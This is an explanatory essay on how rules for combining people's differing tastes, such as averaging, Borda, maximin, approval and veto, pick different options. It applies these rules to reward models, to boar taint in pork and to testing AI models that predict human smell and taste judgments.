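Even a company that could predict every customer's reaction perfectly might have room on the shelf for only one drink.

Some decisions require one choice for everybody. A scent diffuser in a waiting room gives everyone there the same smell, whether they want it or not, and a school kitchen that cooks one soup serves it to every child. Other decisions leave room for differences, since a café can list several drinks and a recommendation can vary from person to person. A default recipe in a cooking app lies in between, because users can change it but many won't.

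Suppose the company with the three drinks asks people to rate how much they like each one from 0 to 100. As before, 60 percent smell the floral note in drink A, and the other 40 percent find it merely sour.

| Drink | Liking, the 60% | Liking, the 40% | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (floral) | 85 | 30 | 63 | 30 |
| B (plain) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C (slightly off) | 40 | 50 | 44 | 40 |

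A has the highest average, but B is better for whoever is worst off. If everyone could have their favourite, the average would be 75, which is 12 points more than A's. A and B are only 3 points apart, so the company should check whether it can sell two drinks before deciding how to choose one. If it supplied A by default and half of the 40 percent who prefer B switched to it, the average would still rise to 69.

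### Whose points are worth more

Averaging the scores assumes that a point means the same amount of enjoyment for everyone. The 60 percent who prefer A score it 25 points higher than B, and the 40 percent who prefer B score it 30 points higher than A. A has the higher average because 0.6 × 25 = 15 is more than 0.4 × 30 = 12. But if a point meant over 25 percent more enjoyment for the 40 percent than for the 60 percent, B would give more enjoyment in total.

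One way to put people on an equal footing is to stretch each person's scores so that their least favourite drink gets 0 and their favourite gets 1:

stretched score = (score − person's lowest) / (person's highest − person's lowest)

After stretching, B scores 0.44 among the 60 percent and 1 among the 40 percent, for an average of 0.67. A scores 1 and 0, for an average of 0.60. B now wins, although nobody's enjoyment has changed. The 60 percent used 45 points of the scale and the 40 percent used 30, so stretching makes a point from the 40 percent count 1.5 times as much as a point from the 60 percent. B wins whenever that ratio is above 1.25.

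Stretching stops people from gaining influence by using extreme numbers, but it also treats everyone as if they had the same amount at stake. Nora might rate the drinks 61, 60 and 59 because she can hardly tell them apart. Stretching turns these scores into 1, 0.5 and 0, so her faint preference counts as much as Lena's disgust.

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that we can observe which of two things a person prefers, but not whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, so any comparison of satisfaction between people is a value judgment. Another economist, John Harsanyi, replied in the 1950s that people constantly make these comparisons by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. Such comparisons are hard to avoid. For example, a cook who stops serving a soup because it makes one child gag, although the other children slightly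 prefer it, has compared the children's feelings.

Harsanyi's method works less well when people's sense organs differ, because someone who has never smelled violets can't easily imagine liking or hating them. But a single smell receptor probably doesn't affect how much people enjoy music or mind a headache. Magnitude matching with tones or weights relies on a similar assumption, so the company could reasonably use it to compare the two groups on average, though not Omar and Lena as individuals.

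Halpern and colleagues describe another option, multiplying people's scores instead of adding them. An answer worth 2 to everyone and an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half have the same average, but multiplying favours the first, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. For the drinks, the averages calculated this way, called geometric means, are 56 for A and 60 for B, so B wins. Doubling one group's scores would not change the winner, so the company no longer needs to know whose points are worth more. But it still needs to know what a score of zero means, because adding 100 to every score would make A win narrowly, by 160.6 to 160.

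### Majorities, compromises and vetoes

Many rules for combining people's preferences into one choice or ranking use only each person's choices or rankings. Majority rule compares two options at a time, so if 60 percent of people prefer A to B and 60 percent prefer A to C, it picks A. The Borda score, which ordinary reward models follow, can still put B first.

Developers can switch between these two rules without noticing. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers record only the majority's answer for each pair and discard the size of the majority as noise. A reward model trained on such labels ranks options by the number of majority contests they win, which is known as Copeland's rule. A would win two contests, B one and C none. The company would then choose A instead of B from the same raters' answers, because of a step that looks like routine data cleaning.

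Maximin selects the option whose lowest score is highest. Here it selects B, and it would do so even if only one person in a thousand disliked A. This can become unworkable in a large population, because almost every food disgusts somebody, and the lowest rating may come from a person who misread the form. A company could instead protect the least satisfied tenth of its customers. Both rules compare scores between people, because they treat Lena's 30 as worse than somebody else's 40.

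Under approval voting, people mark every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. If they accept anything they rate at 50 or above, B wins because everyone accepts it, while 60 percent accept A and 40 percent accept C. If they accept only what they rate at 70 or above, A wins because 60 percent still accept it and nobody accepts B. Asking "Would you drink this?" could therefore produce a different winner from asking "Would you pay for this?"

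Under a veto rule, each person strikes out the option they most want to avoid. Among the drinks, 60 percent of people strike out C, 40 percent strike out A and nobody strikes out B. The rule suits the waiting room, where people can't get away from the smell. If one objection were enough to exclude a scent, probably none would remain, but leaving the room unscented may be the best choice anyway.

The number of people who must smell the floral note for A to win depends on the rule. In the table, each group's scores stay fixed and only the group sizes change.

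| Rule | Winner at 60% | Share who must smell the note for A to win |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | A | over 50% |
| Average liking | A | over 55% |
| Average of stretched scores | B | over 64% |
| Borda | B | over 67% |
| Maximin | B | 100% |
| Approval at 50 or above | B | A can only tie, at 100% |
| Veto of one drink each | B | A can only tie, at 100% |

The same rule can therefore pick different drinks in different populations. If the floral note is β-ionone and only people with two weak copies of OR5A1 fail to smell it, about 81 percent of people in African populations would smell it, 52 percent in European ones and 42 percent in East Asian ones. In the African populations, drink A would win under the first four rules in the table. In the European ones, it would win under majority rule but lose when drinks are ranked by average liking. In the East Asian ones, it would lose under every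 rule.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet four reasonable demands at once. The rule should produce a consistent collective ranking from any combination of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should place it higher. The collective order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. No single person should always get their way.

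Borda fails the third demand. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.6, but if the company withdraws C, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B and C was no one's favourite. Stretched scores have the same fault. Removing C changes the range of the 60 percent's scores, so the averages become 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

Majority rule fails the first demand. Suppose 40 percent of people rank the drinks A, B, C, 35 percent rank them B, C, A, and 25 percent rank them C, A, B. Then 65 percent prefer A to B, 75 percent prefer B to C, and 60 percent prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

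The theorem does not show that every collective choice is arbitrary. An and Du observe that guarantees in this field usually concern the worst case and ignore what real data look like. With the original 60 and 40 percent, majority rule gives the consistent order A, B, C. It is also reliable when options differ along a single line, such as the amount of sugar in a drink, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their own ideal. The majorities then can't form a circle, and the middle person's favourite wins. Smells differ in too many ways for a company to count on this.

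Arrow's proof also concerns rankings, so ratings can avoid its result. Average liking meets all four demands if people's scores are comparable and do not depend on which other drinks are in the test. The first condition raises Robbins's problem of comparing between people, and Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that ratings do not avoid Arrow's result unless they can be compared in this way. The second condition needs checking, since a mediocre drink may seem better next to a bad one.

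### Training without a single score

Some recent methods train AI models without reducing people's choices to one score per option. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues survey, developers first train a model to predict what share of people would prefer one answer to another. The main model then plays a game against versions of itself. Each side proposes an answer, and its payoff is the predicted share of people who would prefer that answer to the other side's. The goal of training is to find a mix of answers that no rival mix would beat more than half the time. In the ideal case, this mix is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery.

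When majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery picks among the options at random. In the example with three groups, it selects A 50 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 30 percent. Any single drink would lose a majority vote to some other drink, but no drink or mix of drinks beats this lottery on average.

When one option beats all the others, the lottery always selects it. In the population split 60 to 40, Nash learning would therefore propose A every time, and the 40 percent would always get their least favourite drink. Nash learning avoids some of Borda's oddities by not using a single score, but it protects this minority less than Borda does.

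The stronger argument for Nash learning is that it better limits how much liking can be lost because a rule uses only people's choices. Halpern and colleagues measure this loss by distortion, which is the highest average liking any option could achieve divided by the average the rule achieves, in the worst case compatible with the observed choices. Distortion depends on η, which is large when people reliably choose what they like better even if the difference is small. For large η, the distortion of a Bradley–Terry reward model can reach at least about η. Nash learning keeps it to about half of η, and no rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee less. The loss can be much smaller in ordinary cases. In the drinks example, Borda's choice of B over A loses only 3 points out of 63.

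Another method fits a small set of reward functions whose combined choices match the splits in the data. For the drinks, the only combination of rankings that reproduces every comparison exactly gives a weight of 60 percent to a function that ranks them A, B, C and 40 percent to one that ranks them B, C, A.

If the company picks one of the two functions at random each time, it serves A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, for an average liking of 61.8. Serving A every time would score higher, because random draws often give people the drink they like less. Random draws make more sense in a waiting room with regular visitors, who would each get their preferred scent on some days. A chatbot can usually do better than a random or fixed choice by giving both answers and saying whom each one suits.

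### Androstenone in pork

Pork producers face this choice. The fat of uncastrated male pigs can contain androstenone, which only some people find unpleasant, and skatole, which smells of faeces. Together they cause boar taint, an unpleasant smell and flavour in cooked meat. Kim, Skwarczynski and Stephenson (2026) report in *GnRH-Based Immunocastration Vaccines* that almost everyone can detect skatole, but 40 to 50 percent of people are partly or completely unable to smell androstenone.

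Lunde, Egelandsdal and colleagues (2012), in *Genetic Variation of an Odorant Receptor OR7D4 and Sensory Perception*, tested whether the androstenone receptor gene predicts how much people like pork containing androstenone. They gave 13 consumers and 10 professional assessors in Norway minced pork with up to 7.5 parts per million (ppm) of added androstenone and hardly any skatole. Consumers with two copies of RT, the working form of OR7D4, disliked the flavour and smell of the cooked meat more than carriers of the impaired WM form did. The two groups' ratings of the smell during frying did not clearly differ.

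Lunde and colleagues tested only 13 consumers, and their tainted samples contained at least 3 ppm of androstenone, more than in most consumer research. Genotype explained 40 percent of the variation in how strong androstenone smelled, but they had recruited about equal numbers of sensitive and insensitive people, which tends to raise that figure. A larger study, *Olfactory training in specific anosmia to androstenone*, found no significant genetic difference between 88 people who couldn't smell androstenone and 49 who could. Most people in both groups had two RT copies (65 and 78 percent). Among those who could smell it, the 11 with a WM copy found it more pleasant than the others did. The gene seems to affect how much people like the smell, but a producer could not use it to identify which customers would complain.

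In *Consumer acceptance in the European Union and in third countries*, a study for the European Commission, Backus, Snoek and colleagues (2014) tested people's sense of smell instead of their genes. They had 476 women in Denmark, France, Italy and Poland compare patties from uncastrated and castrated pigs. Depending on the country, 62 to 71 percent of the women were insensitive to androstenone. The next table gives the estimated share of consumers who would be dissatisfied with the meat.

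| Androstenone in the fat | Skatole 0.1 ppm | Skatole 0.2 ppm | Skatole 0.3 ppm | Skatole 0.4 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 ppm | 16% | 29% | 39% | 47% |
| 1.07 ppm | 20% | 32% | 41% | 47% |
| 2.07 ppm | 24% | 35% | 42% | 47% |

Skatole matters much more than androstenone, which makes a difference only when skatole is low. Backus and colleagues write that limits should depend on how much dissatisfaction a company accepts, and they don't recommend one limit for everybody. By their estimates, a company that accepts 25 percent dissatisfaction could allow 0.16 ppm of skatole in meat with little androstenone, but only 0.10 ppm in meat with 2.07 ppm of androstenone.

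These estimates are averages over sensitive and insensitive people, so they don't show who is dissatisfied. In a pilot study with 383 German consumers, 55 percent of those very sensitive to androstenone disliked meat from uncastrated pigs, compared with 33 percent of insensitive people. A company that wanted to protect very sensitive people would need a stricter limit than one based on the average, though a good deal of the dislike has nothing to do with androstenone.

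Regulators come closer to a veto. European Union meat inspection rules, as published by EUR-Lex (2023), require official veterinarians to declare fresh meat unfit if it has "a pronounced sexual odour". This provision had only moved from the general regulation to more detailed rules when Kim and colleagues wrote that EU law had dropped it. It sets no concentration limit, so the result can depend on who smells the meat. In the United States, inspectors should also condemn carcasses with boar taint, according to *Public and industry knowledge and perceptions of US swine industry castration practices*.

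Slaughterhouses that accept uncastrated males often employ trained people to sniff the carcasses. *Developing and Understanding Olfactory Evaluation of Boar Taint* explains that these people must first prove they can smell androstenone, one of the two main compounds that cause the taint, since about 55 percent of people tested in Belgium could not. The meat therefore has to satisfy assessors who are more sensitive to androstenone than the typical customer. *Dossier Alternatives to castration of piglets*, from the Flemish agricultural research institute ILVO, describes a Danish slaughterhouse that measures both compounds chemically instead. Producers can also mix tainted meat into processed products, sometimes with smoke or seasoning, so they don't have to apply one standard to all their meat.

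Many producers prevent most boar taint by castrating male piglets. *Welfare of pigs on farm*, from the EU's food safety authority (EFSA), states that surgical castration without anaesthesia is painful at any age. ILVO estimates that about 4 percent of uncastrated males have boar taint. At that rate, castrating 100 piglets would keep it out of about four carcasses. Kim and colleagues give a range of 5 to 40 percent, which would raise that number to between 5 and 40.

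European pork organisations pledged in 2010 to abandon surgical castration by 2018, but *Change in Norwegian consumer attitudes towards piglet castration* reports that they missed the deadline. The campaign group Eurogroup for Animals estimates that EU farmers still castrate between 64.5 and 125 million piglets a year. A vaccine that suppresses the pigs' sex hormones costs about 3.50 euros per animal and reduces the two compounds that cause boar taint. Over half of male pigs in Brazil and Australia receive it, but only about 3 percent in the EU do. The Belgian research institute ILVO attributes the low EU figure to the industry's doubts about whether consumers would accept the vaccine.

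ILVO's survey of 4,700 consumers in 16 European countries resembles an approval vote. Of the respondents, 85 percent accepted castration with anaesthesia or pain relief, 71 percent accepted the vaccine, and 50 percent accepted meat from uncastrated males. Approval voting would select the first option. The pigs' interests affected that result only through respondents who cared about them.

### Whether a biological preference deserves more weight

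Suppose one group of customers dislikes drink A because of a receptor gene, and an equally large group dislikes it because a similar drink once made them sick. The company could ask whether the first group's dislike should count for more.

One argument for accommodating people whose tastes differ for biological reasons is that they didn't choose their receptors and can't change their genes. If some people could learn to like A and others never could, it seems fair to ask the first group to adapt. Accessible design appears to follow the same principle. Good designers don't rely on red and green alone to distinguish the lines on a chart, because some colour-blind readers can't learn to tell them apart.

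A disgusting smell is arguably just as unpleasant whatever caused the disgust. If both groups rate A at 30 for liking and their scores are comparable, serving A harms them equally. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that someone who deliberately cultivates an expensive taste has a weaker claim to have society pay for it, but his argument depends on choice, not biology. A child who grew up without spicy food didn't choose to dislike it, and the customer who got sick didn't choose their dislike either.

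Learned aversions can also be as hard to change as inherited ones. One bout of food poisoning can put a person off a food for years, while smell training sometimes overcomes a specific anosmia. But training can also make a food less pleasant. One participant in the study by Lunde and colleagues had two RT copies but couldn't smell androstenone at first. After six weeks of sniffing it daily, that person could smell it and gave the tainted pork low scores. A producer who assumes that customers will get used to boar taint could be wrong about some of them.

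How long a dislike lasts matters, because an aversion that fades after three glasses causes less displeasure than a lifelong one. But the company can find this out by letting people try the drink several times, without needing to know whether the cause is genetic.

The comparison with colour blindness applies only to people who can't detect something, not to people who dislike it. A colour-blind reader who can't tell two lines on a chart apart loses information, as does someone who can't smell that fish has gone off or that gas is leaking. Designers usually add a second signal, such as a dashed line or a gas alarm, which barely inconveniences other people. It helps just as much if illness or injury caused the loss, so designers have no reason to ask about the cause. A school kitchen should protect a child who can't smell spoiled food, but that does not make one child's inherited dislike of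 broccoli more important than another's learned dislike.

Some acquired preferences have a particularly strong claim to be accommodated. If a school serves pork to a child whose religion forbids it, the harm goes beyond a meal she doesn't enjoy. Most people would accommodate her before a child with a mild inherited dislike of coriander, and the reason has nothing to do with how changeable either preference is.

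Biology can still be useful as evidence. People can gain influence by exaggerating their dislikes, and a genotype is harder to fake than a rating. A genotype can also suggest that a difference will last. But most aversions have no known gene, and even the OR7D4 gene poorly predicts who can smell androstenone. A company that gave extra weight to genetically confirmed dislikes would favour people whose receptors scientists have studied.

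## Testing a model against human noses and tongues

Suppose a model receives the ingredient lists and photos of two plant-based burgers and predicts which one a panel will find more like beef. It is right 66 percent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, but no model could reach 100 percent, because a second panel would rank some of the pairs differently. To judge the model's score, developers first need to know how often people agree with one another and with their own earlier judgments.

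### Setting the bar

Developers can measure three kinds of agreement. Comparing one person with the rest of the panel shows how well a single taster would do in the model's place. Comparing two halves of the panel shows how reliable the panel's average is. Comparing one person's repeated judgments of the same sample shows how much of their judgment any model could predict.

*TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) draws on over 21,000 evaluations of 215 plant-based meats and dairy products. The nonprofit NECTAR collected them from untrained tasters, with at least 100 tasters per product. The benchmark uses the tasters' ratings of how similar each product was to the animal version, not how much they liked it. For each of 935 pairs of products in the same category, such as burgers or yogurt, a model has to predict which product has the higher average similarity rating.

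| What the benchmark compares | Share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 |
| One panelist and another panelist | 0.547 |
| The median panelist and the average of the others | 0.650 |
| The best model and the panel's average, on pairs that panelists rated | 0.661 |
| The best model and the panel's average, on all pairs | 0.683 |
| Half of the panel and the other half | 0.825 |

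The best model combines a Bradley–Terry model trained on the products' features with the answers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model not trained on these ratings. Its score of 0.661 can be compared directly with the median panelist's 0.650 because both come from products that panelists tasted as part of the same set. The model's uncertainty range is 0.604 to 0.716, so the test shows that the two are about equally good, not that the model is better.

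Thomas and colleagues report no repeat tastings by the same person, so the third kind of agreement is missing.

### How high a perfect model could score

The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given how unreliable the human ratings are. Thomas and colleagues use the agreement between halves, 0.825, as an approximate ceiling. A perfect model could beat it. Each half's average contains chance errors, so two sets of errors pull the halves apart. A perfect model adds no errors, and the full panel's average is steadier than either half's because it includes twice as many people. For correlations, the ceiling is

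highest possible correlation = √(2r / (1 + r))

where r is the correlation between the halves. If r is 0.69, a perfect model could reach 0.90. A similar calculation for TasteBench gives a ceiling of about 0.91, if 0.825 is the share of pairs that both halves put in the same order and the errors follow a bell curve.

The value of 0.69 comes from the second DREAM challenge, described in *A semantic-based community model for high-fidelity tuning of olfactory mixture distances* (Satarifard, Sisson and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-six teams tried to predict how different two mixtures of odorants smell. For the final test, 34 people sniffed three vials, two of which held the same mixture, and picked the odd one out. The more often they succeeded, the greater the measured distance between the two mixtures. On 46 hidden pairs, the average prediction of six leading entries correlated with the measured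 distances at 0.57. A version that used only predicted descriptive words for each odorant, such as "fruity", reached 0.61.

Satarifard and colleagues see room for improvement because 0.61 is below 0.69. If the true ceiling is 0.90, there is much more room, and the better version captures less than half of the variation a perfect model could predict.

The formula also explains how a model's ratings can correlate more strongly with people's average ratings than two halves of the human group correlate with each other. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked language models to rate how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes are. For spoken consonants, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.57, while the two halves of the human group correlated at 0.46. A perfect model could have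 reached 0.79, so GPT-4 was neither perfect nor better than people at judging consonants. For taste, the best correlation was 0.54, from GPT-3.5. The study didn't test smell.

A ceiling also depends on how researchers divide the ratings. If they put different people in each half, lasting differences between people lower the agreement between halves, just as noise does. If they divide each person's trials, the same people contribute to both halves, and their peculiarities raise the agreement, even though a model trained on other people can't predict them. Satarifard and colleagues call their split "within-subject" in one place and "across-subject" in another, so it is unclear which kind of ceiling the 0.69 supports.

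They also tested 50 new pairs of mixtures on 16 people, who rated every pair again at least a day later. The average ratings from the two sessions correlated at 0.74, and the better version of the model correlated with people's ratings at 0.54. With so few people, two or three with specific anosmias could noticeably shift an average, and would shift it the same way in both sessions.

### What it means to match the median panelist

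Smell models are compared with individual panelists largely because of the Principal Odor Map, a model that predicts how a molecule smells from its structure. Monell Center's *A Step Closer to Digitizing the Sense of Smell* (2023) describes a test in which 15 trained panelists smelled 400 odorants and rated how well each of 55 words applied. For 53 percent of the molecules, the model came closer to the panel's average than the typical panelist did. The announcement also says that the model predicted the average better than any single panelist, but the 53 percent figure suggests a narrow advantage over a typical one.

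Comparisons like this put panelists at a disadvantage. They report what they smell and lose points wherever that differs from the average. If Nora truthfully reports no violets in the raspberry juice, her answer counts as an error. Suppose every panelist gives perfectly repeatable ratings, each 10 points above or below the average. A model that misses the average by 8 points then predicts it better than any of them, although each panelist knows exactly how strong the juice smells to them.

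An average of just a few people's judgments can match another person's better than one person's judgments do. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* (Mascart, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared written descriptions of the same molecules from three collections, treating each collection as one observer. On a scale where identical descriptions score 1, two observers' descriptions had an average similarity of 0.58, while an average of two observers had a similarity of 0.61 to the third. When the average included the observer it was compared with, the similarity rose to 0.87, so a fair test has to leave that observer out. The paper's model, which writes descriptions from a molecule's structure, scored 0.51. Mascart and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict averages might exceed the agreement between two people.

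The median panelist's score in TasteBench also measures how well the group average predicts one person. If the panelist and the average rank 65 percent of pairs the same way, a shop that knew the average perfectly would predict that panelist's rankings only 65 percent of the time. The best model predicts the average imperfectly, so it would be right about 57 percent of the time if its errors are unrelated to the panelist's personal differences. Another panelist's rankings would match 54.7 percent of the time. The model is therefore about as good as a typical taster at predicting the group, but only slightly better than another panelist at predicting one person.

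For a company choosing a single recipe, predicting the group's judgment may be enough. Panels are expensive, and small companies often rely on three to five untrained employees. But a model that "matches the median panelist" can't necessarily predict what that panelist will taste.

### Where the right answers come from

A model can also score well because people have written a lot about the things in the test. For *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026), Makri, Minsky and colleagues asked language models 1,010 questions about smell. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.4 percent. All the models scored higher, by about 7 percentage points on average, when the questions gave a compound's name instead of a code for its structure. Makri and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on associations between words. These scores date from early 2026,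 and newer models would probably do better.

The best models were right 92 percent of the time about whether a molecule has a smell, but only 35 percent of the time when choosing among four levels of similarity between mixtures. When asked which of two molecules is more pleasant, the best model agreed with the average human rating 74.9 percent of the time. The benchmark uses only pairs whose average ratings differ by at least 10 points out of 100. It would help to know how often one person's choice matches the average.

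Some questions asked which receptors and receptor variants an odorant activates. The models as a group were fairly good at recognising when the standard form of OR2W1 responds, the human smell receptor known to respond to the widest range of odorants. But Claude Opus 4.6 never chose the D296N variant in the 24 cases where it was a correct answer, while GPT-5.2 Pro chose it in 19. A developer who wants a language model to work out what Nora smells from her genotype should therefore test the model's knowledge of each relevant variant.

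In an earlier experiment, *Sniff AI* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 40 participants sniffed essential oils and extracts and described them without naming them. A system based on a language model then had up to three guesses at which of 20 scents was being described. It succeeded in 22 of 80 rounds, or 27.5 percent, compared with 15 percent for three random guesses. It identified lemon every time, but never rose, jasmine or rosemary. The system compared the descriptions with short catalogue entries about each oil's source, so some of its failures may reflect those entries more than a poor knowledge of smells.

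Predictions in the second DREAM challenge also relied heavily on descriptive words. Without them, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.41. The words came from models trained on descriptions of single molecules, and those descriptions depend on what their writers could smell. In one team's entry, errors tended to be larger where the model relied more on the label "violet". Differences in people's ability to smell β-ionone could explain this, but so could chance, because there were 138 labels and only 46 pairs of mixtures.

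Thomas and colleagues checked whether Gemini was relying on product reviews from its training data. Gemini identified a specific product in 12.5 percent of pairs but was not significantly more accurate on them. Telling it to ignore brands barely changed its accuracy, from 0.639 to 0.634. Gemini could still have used a product's reputation without mentioning the product, so a stronger test would use products released after it was trained.

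Developers should also compare a model with a simple rule. In a forerunner of TasteBench, described in *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?* (Thomas, Yee and colleagues, 2025), the best language model ordered 64 percent of pairs correctly. A rule based on the nutrition label, such as predicting that the product with more sodium tastes saltier, got 67 percent right. On TasteBench, measuring how far a product's features are from those of the animal version gives about 57 percent, so the current models do improve on this simple rule.

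### Noise or real differences

Thomas and colleagues argue that the panel's average is the right target because individual panelists agree little with one another. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and got 0.077. The average is reliable, and it is what a company with one product to sell needs to know.

A reliable average doesn't show that people taste the same thing, though. If α is treated as the reliability of a single rating, the reliability of an average over n people is

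reliability of the average = nα / (1 + (n − 1)α)

With α at 0.077, the reliability of the panel's average rating is 0.81 for 50 people and 0.89 for 100. A large panel can therefore produce a steady average even if its members hardly agree, whether they disagree because of noise or lasting differences between them.

The next table divides the variation in ratings from two invented panels into the parts introduced earlier. Both panels would produce an α of about 0.08.

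| Panel | Shared view of the products | Lasting personal differences | Noise | Correlation when people taste again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 8% | 2% | 90% | 0.10 |
| Divided | 8% | 62% | 30% | 0.70 |

The average contains most of what a model could learn from the noisy panel, but in the divided panel, a model that predicted the average perfectly would miss almost nine tenths of the predictable variation. The published figures fit both panels equally well. Habits of scoring everything high or low could partly explain the low α, but they can't explain why two panelists put only 54.7 percent of pairs in the same order.

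The argument for averages is therefore sound for a company that has to choose one recipe, but low agreement can't show that individual differences are unpredictable. NECTAR's panelists already come in on two days, and serving each of them one or two of the same products both times would do much to settle whether those differences are predictable.

### A test that would tell them apart

The test should repeat some samples without telling people which ones. Comparing how closely people agree with themselves and with one another would then show how much of the disagreement is lasting, as it did for the New Yorkers' ratings of odour strength. In the second DREAM challenge, each person sniffed each pair about four times, so those data may already show whether the same people keep failing to tell certain mixtures apart.

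Developers should also give the model each prompt more than once. When Thomas and colleagues did this with Gemini, its answer changed for about 29 percent of pairs, even at the setting meant to make answers as consistent as possible.

Researchers should also check what is in the vials. A chemist who examined 50 of the samples used to test the Principal Odor Map found a few with significant impurities. In one, traces left over from making the molecule gave off a buttery smell that overpowered the molecule's own. The panel had described the vial accurately, while the model had predicted the smell of the pure molecule.

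Repeated ratings show that people differ but not why, so the panelists should also take a sniff test or a gene test for the odorants that matter most to the product. Developers can then report a separate score for each group, measured against that group's own average. They should choose the groups before looking at the results, because with enough groups the model will do badly on some by chance. They should also base the groups on a separate test, because sorting people by the same ratings the model has to predict will produce differences between groups even if those ratings are pure noise.

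A small group needs its own noise ceiling. If people within each group agree as little as TasteBench's panelists do, a perfect model's predictions would correlate at 0.94 with the average of 100 people but at only 0.79 with the average of 20. So a somewhat lower score for the smaller group doesn't prove that the model predicts that group's judgments less accurately. Recruiting extra people who can't smell the odorant makes the comparison more informative than a random sample would.

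The developers should also compare the predicted distribution of ratings with the observed one. As in the earlier example, suppose 60 percent of people rate a drink's smell at 80 and 40 percent rate it at 20. The next table compares three models by how far their predicted ratings would have to move, on average, to match the real ones.

| Prediction | Predicted average | Average move needed |
|---|---|---|
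| Everyone rates it 56 | 56 | 28.8 points |
| A bell curve around 56 with the correct spread | 56 | about 16 points |
| 60% rate it 80 and 40% rate it 20 | 56 | 0 points |

All three would get a perfect score against the panel's average. The third also gets the distribution right, but it could still be wrong about who gives which rating. In the first DREAM challenge, Li and colleagues had to predict each person's ratings separately, whereas the second challenge scored only distances for the whole group.

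### How a good score can hide a failure

Suppose 100 people each taste ten drinks, two of which contain β-ionone. Eighty people smell violets in those two drinks and the other 20 don't. Nobody smells violets in the other eight drinks. A model predicts that everyone will smell violets in the two drinks with β-ionone and in none of the others. The table shows how often the model is right.

| People | Eight drinks without β-ionone | Two drinks with β-ionone | All ten drinks |
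|---|---|---|---|
| 80 who can smell it | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 who can't | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Everyone | 100% | 80% | 96% |

The model gets 960 of the 1,000 answers right, but it is wrong every time a difference in people's sense of smell changes the answer. Reporting results by group helps, but 80 percent for the smaller group still sounds respectable. The complete failure appears only when the developers look at that group's answers for the two drinks on which the groups differ. If they had scored the model against the majority's answer for each drink, it would have got 100 percent.

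Real benchmarks can hide failures in the same way. TasteBench has a companion test in which models sort molecules by taste. Only six of its 2,254 test molecules have the savoury taste umami. One model sorted 89.4 percent of the molecules correctly overall but recognised only two of the six. Missing all six would lower a model's overall accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points.

The best model's food scores also vary, from 0.83 for creamer to 0.30 for breaded chicken filets, a score worse than guessing. Among eight mozzarella substitutes, it ranked the panel's top choice last. Each category has few products, so some of these failures may be bad luck. Makri and colleagues found a clearer pattern. When two mixtures smelled similar, the language models recognised the similarity about 85 percent of the time if the mixtures shared many molecules, but were almost always wrong if they shared few.

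### Signs of each failure

| What has gone wrong | What the results look like |
|---|---|
| The ratings are mostly noise | People agree with themselves hardly more than with one another |
| The model has learned only the average | It does well against the panel's average, but adding a person's sniff-test result doesn't change its prediction |
| The model fails a minority | The group's ratings are repeatable, but the model scores far below the group's own ceiling on samples with one particular odorant |
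| The model has learned rating habits | It predicts the numbers people write down but not which of two samples they rate higher |
| The model relies on remembered text | Its score falls when structures replace names or when the products are new |
| The predicted spread is wrong | The average is right, but far more or far fewer people than predicted give ratings close to it |
| The sample is impure | Most panelists contradict the model in the same way, and chemical analysis finds something else in the vial |

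These signs can mislead when a test covers only one population. NECTAR recruited its tasters in two American cities, and Thomas and colleagues say they haven't tested whether the results hold in other markets. A model of violet-scented drinks could pass every check in Lagos, where most people probably notice the scent, and still be wrong about most customers in Shanghai. Before selling there, the company should recruit a local panel with plenty of people who can smell β-ionone and plenty who can't.
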